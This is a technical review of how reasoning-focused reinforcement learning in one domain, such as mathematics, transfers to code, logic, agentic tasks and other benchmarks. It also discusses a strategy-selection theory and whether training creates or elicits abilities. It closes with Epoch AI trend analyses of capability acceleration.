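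Qwen2.5 improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues propose that pretraining explains the difference. They suggest that training in almost any domain can bring out abilities the model already has in mathematics, code and science, which were common in its pretraining data. Logic grids were less common, so the model still has to learn to solve them.

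Results with repeated attempts fit this account. On the AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its fully trained version once both had 64 attempts per problem. Training had made correct answers more frequent but had not enabled the model to solve new problems. On Zebra puzzles, which are logic problems solved by combining clues to fill in a grid, training on all of GURU enabled both sizes of model to solve puzzles that the original models could not. The 32-billion-parameter AIME results fit the account less well, because the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

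Nobody measured the exposure directly, and difficulty could also explain the results. Even within mathematics and code, training on other domains helped mainly on easier tests such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and much less on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench. Many of the logic and simulation tests were also among the hardest for the original models, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

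Answer format may also affect the results. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit its influence by training each run until accuracy stopped rising and by including the larger model, which follows instructions better from the start. Both model sizes showed much the same pattern, so formatting is less likely to explain the differences between domains, although it may still account for some of each gain over the original model.

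Two earlier models trained mainly on mathematics, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, scored 0.5% and 1.2% on Zebra puzzles. The model trained on all of GURU, which was built from the same 32-billion-parameter network, scored 45.2%. At least on this test, a large gain in mathematics barely carried over.

The mixed run matched or exceeded each single-domain run on tests in that run's domain. It trained on the same 3,000 problems as each single-domain run, plus 15,000 from the other five domains, so the extra problems did little harm. A developer could therefore improve a model in all six domains at once by training on each directly, with almost no contribution from transfer.

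The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either the full range of mathematics problems or mainly hard ones. Training on the hard set gave a higher AIME score (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower HumanEval score (73.1% against 82.3%). HumanEval accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps on the hard set. LiveCodeBench scores barely differed between the runs.

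### From mathematics to code

Models that already reason at length offer a cleaner test, because they have much less to learn about how to present an answer. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They then used reinforcement learning to train both models on about 49,000 mathematics problems and no code.

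| Model | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.0% | 53.6% | 37.6% | 44.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 50.2% | 67.4% | 53.1% | 58.9% |

Measured in log-odds, the coding gain was 48% as large as the AIME 2025 gain for the smaller model and 33% as large for the larger one. It was about half as large as the AIME 2024 gain for both models. These ratios are far from zero, though they depend on how steeply each test's scores rise with ability as well as on transfer. The gains after most of the mathematics training were smaller on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, from February to May 2025, at 3.5 and 3.0 points.

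For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which learned mathematics by imitation. It scored 63.0% on AIME 2025 but only 19.3% on LiveCodeBench. Its training differed in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the controlled comparison by Huan and colleagues.

The coding gains were largest on problems that involved mathematics, counting and combinatorics. Scores also rose on every other coding topic, including string handling and graphs, so shared mathematical content can't explain all of the transfer. Habits such as checking a case or abandoning a failed approach would help with all of these topics, but the experiment did not test which habits carried over.

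Chen and colleagues then trained the same models on 8,520 programming problems. This raised the smaller model's LiveCodeBench score by another 7.4 points, about as much as the mathematics training had. The larger model gained 2.5 points, less than half its gain from mathematics. The mathematics training came first and used almost six times as many problems, so these figures don't show that mathematics problems improve programming more than programming problems do. Neither model's AIME scores changed by more than a point during the code training.

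### Law, medicine and logic puzzles

Contest programming is close to mathematics because both have exact answers and reward careful deduction from a short statement. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on less similar tasks, including legal, financial and medical reasoning and checking claims against tables.

One study first compared 18 released models with their originals on 16 benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Eight models got worse even in their own domains, and six improved outside them. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. Because mathematics improved more than code, the training probably fixed something more basic than reasoning in at least some of these models.

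Hu and colleagues experimented on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on a mixture of other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics but lost an average of 1.8 points elsewhere, improving on code and getting worse on the group covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The code copy also got worse on that group.

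The copy trained on other subjects improved at mathematics but got worse on the tests of law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues conclude that these subjects have little reasoning in common, so practice in one doesn't necessarily help with another. Similarly, Fino1-8B, a released model trained on finance, scored 48% on TabFact, the test of checking claims against tables, while the model it was trained from scored 64%.

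Some of these tests may measure formatting more than reasoning. The model that Fino1-8B was trained from scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, far below random guessing on a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. The losses outside mathematics also depend on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on it.

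Larger models do not necessarily transfer more. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems from GURU. They used both base and instruction-tuned models and ran each configuration three times. Scores improved on mathematics tests ranging from school exercises to the AIME, but stayed nearly flat at every model size on HumanEval, a coding test, and SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge.

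On Zebra puzzles, the larger models got worse as training went on, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training in mathematics interferes with other kinds of reasoning. Formatting may also explain the decline. The mathematics prompts require a short final answer in a box, while the puzzle prompt requires a complete table in a strict data format. A model could get worse at writing such tables while still being able to solve the puzzle. The test had only 200 puzzles, so one run's score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, and small changes are weak evidence of a real difference.

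### From reasoning to agents

The studies described so far mostly used problems that a model answers in a single response, while newer experiments test transfer between agentic tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in five: WebShop (an online shop), SearchQA (finding answers with a search engine), TextCraft (a crafting game), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a simple grid world).

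The table shows the change in score from the original model, in percentage points.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

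The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. A 3-billion-parameter version gained 3.3 points in the others. Without BabyAI as a test, where the original model already scored 67%, the 3.4-point average falls to 1.7 points.

The biggest gain came from training on SearchQA, which taught the model to search more effectively in WebShop. Before training, the model tended to paste a customer's whole request into the search bar. Afterward, it searched for the key details and picked the right product from the results. The biggest loss came from training on BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on this list and struggled in WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%.

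A team led from Meta (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) got worse results with a different model in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or the simulated laboratory SciWorld. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the model's score fell in an environment it had not trained in. One model trained in ALFWorld gained 47 points there, but its WebShop success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.2%.

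The choice of starting models makes these losses look worse. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues trained it first. One starting model had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other also learned from demonstrations in three of the environments. Later drops in WebShop performance are therefore partly due to the model forgetting what it had just learned. The model trained on demonstrations lost less in the environments with demonstrations but more in Sokoban, which had none.

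Writing out reasoning helped preserve some skills outside the training environment. When the version with demonstrations trained in ALFWorld and reasoned before each action, its success rate in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 30.5%. Without written reasoning, the rate fell to 1.0%. Training in ALFWorld worked well either way, so testing only there would not have revealed the difference.

Adding distractions, or irrelevant details, to the environment's descriptions during training usually helped too. After WebShop training with distractions, the same version scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% after training without them and 21.9% before any of this training. The researchers think distractions force a model to look for relevant information instead of relying on the quirks of one environment.

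Mathematics training can also help with agentic work if it includes the relevant actions. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that learned to consult textbooks themselves while working on mathematical proofs did better on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information. Models trained on the same kind of problem with passages chosen for them did worse than the original model, so the improvement seems to have come from practice in searching. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports gains of up to 14.5% on science and coding tests after models trained only on mathematics learned to combine reasoning with tool use.

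Transfer is even easier when training and test tasks both consist of tool calls. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in artificial environments, each with its own database and tools for reading and changing it. A program checks the database at the end of each task. This stage of training added 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 on Tau2-Retail, which test tool use in other environments.

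Imitation again lowered scores more in the opposite direction, from agentic training to academic questions. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B lost 6.9 points on GPQA Diamond after imitating solutions to ALFWorld chores. When reinforcement learning followed the imitation, the model's science and mathematics scores were about the same as before training.

### Why the results conflict

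Five of these studies tested whether mathematics training improves programming, and their answers range from a clear yes to almost no effect.

| Study | Starting model | Mathematics problems | Effect on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3, 14 billion, pretrained only | From MATH and DeepScaler | +10.9 points on LiveCodeBench |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen-based reasoning models, 7 and 14 billion | 49,000 | +6.8 and +5.8 points on LiveCodeBench |
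| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion, pretrained only | 3,000 | Gains on easy tests, much smaller on LiveCodeBench |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen-based reasoning model, 1.5 billion | 40,000 | Average gain over seven tests |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | Over 50,000, mostly hard | Almost none on HumanEval |

The disagreement between Cheng and Tan is the most puzzling, because both teams trained Qwen2.5 on GURU mathematics and tested it on HumanEval. Differences in reporting may explain part of it. Cheng and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best average score across all their tests, which can hide a later decline, while Tan and colleagues followed each model through the whole run. Problem difficulty may also have contributed. Tan and colleagues used the difficulty-filtered problems and put the hardest last, and Cheng and colleagues had seen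 HumanEval scores collapse during training on hard mathematics.

Longer training can widen the gap between domains. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the difference between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere grew during the first pass through the data and then levelled off. When Liu and colleagues doubled the Sokoban training of the version with demonstrations, its success rate in SciWorld fell from 13.0% to 9.7%, although its WebShop rate rose by three points. Chen and colleagues, however, trained for thousands of steps and still improved programming. They started from models that already reasoned well and raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens or more, while Tan and colleagues capped answers at 4,096.

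Much of the remaining conflict between results comes from what each team counts as another domain. Mathematics overlaps far more with contest programming than with contract law. The average change in scores outside the training domain can therefore be positive or negative depending on which tests are included, as Hu and colleagues' mathematics training run shows.

The choice of starting model is the most serious problem for the evidence as a whole. All five programming studies mainly used Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, an effect that was much weaker in other model families. If almost any training brings out skills that Qwen already has, experiments on Qwen will overstate how far reasoning training carries over in general. The agentic results also suggest that findings on Qwen may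 not hold for other models. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi's Qwen model by 5.7 points but lowered the scores of Liu's two Llama versions by 7.8 and 19.2 points, although the starting points and other details also differed.

### From small models to frontier systems

Some of these findings should hold for the much larger models of the leading developers. Transfer between mathematics and contest programming appeared in models of several sizes. Skills carry over best when the new task calls for the same actions, such as searching or calling tools. The pattern across GURU's six domains and the success of mixed training were both much the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The mixed-training result matters because frontier developers train in many domains at once.

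The size of the transfer can't be carried over in the same way. From DeepSeek's V3 to R1, the log-odds rose about two-thirds as much on LiveCodeBench as on the AIME. If the ratio of one half from Chen's models applied, transfer from mathematics could account for about three quarters of R1's gain in programming. If the ratio were one quarter, it could account for little more than a third. Because DeepSeek's training mixed domains, its results can't show which ratio is right.

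Within mathematics, researchers can extrapolate with more confidence. Tan and colleagues fitted the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong, L, as a function of training computation C and model size N:

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), where k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N).

Here k is the learning efficiency, K is its upper limit, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half that limit. E(N) sets the starting level for each size. For base models, the fit gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion parameters. At these values, ten times the computation cuts the error rate by about 10% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by about 25% for one with 72 billion. The researchers fitted these values on models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's efficiency well.

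No such formula exists for transfer, and the evidence on whether larger models transfer better is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in their training domains than outside them, and the decline on Zebra puzzles appeared in larger models too. But if Cheng and colleagues are right about pretraining, frontier models could transfer more widely than small ones, because their pretraining data covers more of every subject. For example, a kind of puzzle that was rare in Qwen2.5's pretraining data may be common in the data for a model released in late 2026.

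Frontier training also differs from these experiments in scale and model architecture. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems, while one pass through 3,000 GURU problems takes 48,000. Tan and colleagues tested only dense networks, which use all their parameters for every token. They caution that their results may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. To measure transfer at the frontier, a developer would have to leave one domain out of a full-scale training run and compare the result with a run that included it.

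## A theory of why training on one kind of problem helps or harms another

In the experiments described so far, the same kind of mathematics training raised some scores outside mathematics and lowered others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the Cheng behind GURU) suggest that a model first picks a strategy, such as simplifying the algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out, and that reasoning training mainly changes which strategies it picks. Training would then help on a new problem if it favoured a strategy that works there, and hurt if it favoured others.

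### Picking a strategy and carrying it out

Suppose that on a new problem the base model (the model before reasoning training) picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and that training favours A and B. According to the central theorem, the fully trained model drops C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, so it picks A with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Assume for now that the model carries out every strategy without mistakes. The success rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 if only A solves the problem, and falls from 0.5 to 0 if only C does.

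In symbols, let π₀(z|x) be the probability that the base model picks strategy z on a new problem x. Let S(x) be the set of strategies that training favoured and M(x) the set that solve the problem. The probability that the trained model picks a working strategy is then

π_RL(M(x)|x) = π₀(S(x) ∩ M(x)|x) / π₀(S(x)|x).

In words, the trained model behaves like the base model restricted to the favoured strategies.

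The favoured strategies depend on both the training data and the new problem x. Each training problem x_i adds support to every strategy that solves it, weighted by c(x, x_i), the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two problems. S(x) contains the strategies with the most total support. Suppose strategies A and B both solve two training problems whose overlaps with x are 0.6 and 0.3, while C solves only the first. A and B each have support of 0.9 and C has 0.6, so S(x) excludes C.

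That is the end point of training. At an earlier time t, the probabilities have moved only part of the way:

π_t(z|x) ∝ π₀(z|x) × Π_i [π_t(z|x_i) / π₀(z|x_i)]^c(x, x_i).

Suppose the base model also starts at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on a single training problem, and partial training moves these probabilities to 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. If the overlap with the new problem is 0.5, the probabilities there become 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33. The combined probability of A and B rises from 0.5 to 0.8 on the training problem and from 0.5 to 0.67 on the new one. In log-odds, the second gain is exactly half the first, matching the overlap of 0.5. In the AceReason experiments, mathematics training produced coding gains that were, in log-odds, between a third and a half as large as the gains in mathematics. Overlaps of about that size could explain this, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure overlaps in a real model.

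Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that reaches the right answer, while imitation trains the model only on the strategy used in the worked solution. If all the worked solutions used B, the imitating model would end up always picking B, and its success on a problem that only A solves would fall from 0.2 to 0. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that imitation lowered most scores outside mathematics while reinforcement learning raised them.

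### Training runs on Qwen and Gemma

Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT reasoning training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run took 200 steps and included about 1.6 million attempts at the problems.

| What the test covers | Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
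| Programming contests | CodeContests | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Planning for agents | ACPBench | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Common sense about time | MC-TACO | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Calling tools | ToolUse | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Questions in conversation | CoQA | 11.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 78.6% |
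| Refusing the right requests | WildGuardTest | 74.0% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 75.9% |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, although some of the changes were under a point. Qwen improved on eight tests and Gemma on four. The theory allows for this because both the starting probabilities and the overlaps depend on the model, but it does not predict which model will gain on which test.

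Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its CodeContests score to 30.2% and its AIME 2024 score to 46.2%, so the benefit extended to math. Its ToolUse score fell slightly further, to 20.6%.

Before training, the same Qwen model scored far higher on ACPBench here than in Huan and colleagues' experiment, but the final scores were almost the same. This supports the earlier suspicion that most of their gain on that test did not come from better reasoning.

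Some of the losses have little to do with reasoning, and one of them hardly counts as a change of strategy. In that case, a ToolUse prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, and the original Qwen answered with a single correct tool call. The trained model made the same call but then invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated its calls, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

Cheng and colleagues looked for changes in strategy more directly by collecting 16 responses from Qwen before training and 16 after it on each of 240 questions. A language model described the main approach in each response, then grouped the responses that shared one. It was not told which version of Qwen had written them. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% interval for the drop, 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, the base model used three methods across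 its 16 responses, while the trained model used binary search every time.

In 12.7% of the trained model's responses, the strategy was absent from the base model's 16 responses to that question. This does not show that training created those strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 10% of the time has an 18.5% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch from the base model would also contain some strategies that the first lacked. In individual cases, though, the shift is too large to be chance. On another programming question, 11 of the trained model's 16 responses (69%) used binary search and none of the base model's did, which implies that the base model uses it less than about 17% of the time.

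### Creating ability or bringing it out

These results bear on a dispute that began in 2025 over whether reasoning training creates ability. If it does, a trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve in any number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with Pass@N on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

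On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. In a test on two of these problems, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models find correct solutions more often without teaching them new ones. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, expanded what a model could solve.

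Liu, Diao and colleagues disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), which reports on unusually long training. They suspected that earlier experiments had trained in a single domain and stopped too soon, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarizes the results: prolonged training kept expanding the range of problems the model could solve on some hard coding and unfamiliar tasks, but the gains levelled off on others. One success was a set of two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the base model did poorly.

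Changes in how often a model uses the strategies it already has could produce both results, without the model gaining or losing any strategy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts (Pass@N) is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For large N, this is close to 100% unless p is very small. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, and training moves these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average success on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%, but average Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to about 55%. If training instead raised the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, Pass@1024 on that problem would rise from about 10% to nearly 100%.

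Cheng and colleagues found both patterns after mathematics training. BoxNet is a puzzle about moving boxes to target squares.

| Model and test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
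| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The AIME changes at 1,024 attempts are weak evidence, since each amounts to two problems out of 30, and most of those problems depended on one to three correct responses. BoxNet is better evidence because it has 100 problems. Gemma solved 14 new ones but became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve, which lowered its score at one attempt. On one of the new problems, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Training on mathematics had turned a rare or absent plan for moving boxes into a common one.

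Pass@N is also a flawed measure of ability because it counts lucky answers. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, the base Qwen reached 100% at 1,024 attempts and the trained version 97.5%. Random guessing would reach 100% too, so the trained model's lower score only means that it was more consistent when wrong. Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if a small language model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model led its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But guessing can't explain all of the results from Yue and colleagues. They read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24.

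Token limits also distort the comparison. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, the statistician Chen Yang (2026) retested nine public models, including four that Yue had used. After correction for multiple tests, none switched from leading its base model to trailing it by a statistically reliable margin as attempts increased. In a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including ProRL's, did fall behind their base model, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. Prolonged training can therefore expand a model's range on puzzles while slightly narrowing it on competition mathematics.

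Yang's data also provide some of the best independent support for the strategy theory. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, it solved one 105 times and the other 0 times. Difficulty alone can't explain this split, but the theory predicts it if training favoured a strategy that works on only one of the problems. In the competition tests, the losses at large N came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

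The most relevant evidence on transfer between domains comes from *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026), which compared 20 released models with their starting models. All 20 had trained on competition mathematics, and most on little or no physics. Sixteen trained with token limits that their starting models rarely hit. On physics problems, these sixteen gained an average of 3.2 points from answering correctly more often. Across four mathematics and physics test sets, problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. The transfer to physics was mostly greater reliability on problems the starting models could already sometimes solve.

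The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create a new ability comes from an experiment that changed the reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reasoning training also failed, because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each software test that a program passed, and switched to all-or-nothing rewards once the model had made some progress. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

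*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that such cases reflect the whole set-up, including search and new information, and not reinforcement learning alone. This seems right here because the same algorithm failed without partial credit. The new skill was also narrow. In related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks but mostly failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

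Results for agents point the same way but are less certain. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching, where the second search depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 test questions, the trained model solved five that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. This difference could easily be chance. The training had no net effect on the number of mathematics problems solved.

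### Assumptions and omissions

Cheng and colleagues assume a fixed library of strategies, each of which the base model has a nonzero probability of picking. Their theory therefore can't describe how a model acquires a strategy it never had. The robot puzzles may be such a case, or the base model may have had a chance of solving them that was too small to show up in 12,800 attempts.

To turn strategy choices into scores, the theory also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on a new problem. This leaves out the possibility that practice in mathematics makes a model more careful with algebra in physics. The gains in reliability on physics problems could come from better execution, better choices of strategy, or both.

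The theory assumes that the model's internal representations are frozen and that the training problems are independent. In practice, the representations change during training, so the overlap between two problems can change too. The theory also uses exact averages, while real training uses only a few attempts per problem. A strategy that the model uses once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16 attempts. The theory therefore overstates how reliably training finds and strengthens rare strategies.

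*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of training problems can make up for some of this. Standard training enabled a Qwen mathematics model to solve some problems it previously couldn't, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When updates were restricted to problems the model failed in all eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests.

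Liu (2026) presents a more pessimistic rival theory in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any training that raises average success on one attempt must lower success on at least one problem. This condition is demanding, and the loss disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Liu also proves that this harm requires strategies to be shared across problems. If each problem had its own set of probabilities, training on one could neither harm nor help another.

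Cheng and colleagues came closest to a forecast when they fitted curves to Qwen's first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. A stronger test of the theory would be to measure the overlaps before training and use them to predict which scores outside mathematics will rise.

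## Trend statistics on whether progress sped up, and where

Published scores give indirect evidence of how much reasoning training improved the leading models, which experiments on small models can't show. If the training transfers widely, progress should have sped up from late 2024 even on tests that developers had little reason to train for.

### Four metrics and eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for changes of pace in four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2. Taking the logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line. The mathematics index combines several problem sets, including FrontierMath and the mock AIME. WeirdML V2 is a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI built both indices with the logistic formula that underlies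 ECI.

The analysts fitted eight curves to each metric, where y is the score and t the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new pace or both |
| Piecewise line | One line that may bend once | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace rises slowly |
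| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on later data. For ECI, the analysts fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on the models that followed. They then added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated the process. They compared the curves mainly by their root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff.

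They also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another only the numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score to date for each day, and a fourth used straight lines between record-setters so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all rose faster than a single line fitted from 2023 onward predicts. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models.

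The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for the split in particular. On each metric, several upward-bending curves forecast about as well as the split. Epoch AI checked this by leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and counting how often another curve forecast best. It concluded that it could not give a precise growth rate. The analysts also chose the split after seeing how fast reasoning models had improved, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known. The three results are not fully independent, because ECI is partly calculated from FrontierMath and mock AIME scores.

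The split does not isolate the effect of reasoning training either, because over the same few months developers also let models write out their reasoning and spent more computation on each answer. Epoch AI acknowledges that its labels cover all three changes. In its data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, longer answers appeared to contribute about as much as training, so they could account for a large part of the jump.

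### Where progress did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single line forecast best. Models kept improving, but Epoch AI found no sign that the pace had changed.

The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may have helped less here because it has not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also says the result could reflect a lack of data, since it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The earliest forecast in this test starts in January 2025, after the full release of o1, so none of the forecasts spans the point when the other metrics sped up.

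If the restrictions explain why progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, the exception is strong evidence against wide transfer, because faster progress on other kinds of programming would not have carried over even to another programming test. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 improved much more at contest programming than at repairing real software. Epoch AI could test this explanation by giving models more attempts and tools on the same tasks. Running more of the older models on WeirdML V2 would help with the shortage of data.

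Epoch AI warns that the metrics that show faster progress lean heavily on mathematics and programming, which developers deliberately targeted and where programs can check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Epoch AI would like to add benchmarks from other domains, but few cover a wide enough range of models to show a trend over several years.

### Dating the first speed-up

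In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. At roughly 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, the doubling time fell from seven and a half months to four. Epoch AI cautions that ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier pace is uncertain too.

April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models can't have caused a change on exactly that date. The method may explain the gap, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before a sudden gain in order to reach it. The best score in Epoch AI's data rose from 127.3 in April 2024 to 142.3 with o1 in December. Over the next 11 months it rose by 11.7 points, or 12.7 a year, so the estimate of 15 a year probably includes part of the jump.

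But some of the early rise came from models without reasoning training. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, 5 points above the April leader, although its interval runs from 125.2 to 134.0. Reasoning training therefore probably explains most, but not necessarily all, of the 2024 speed-up.

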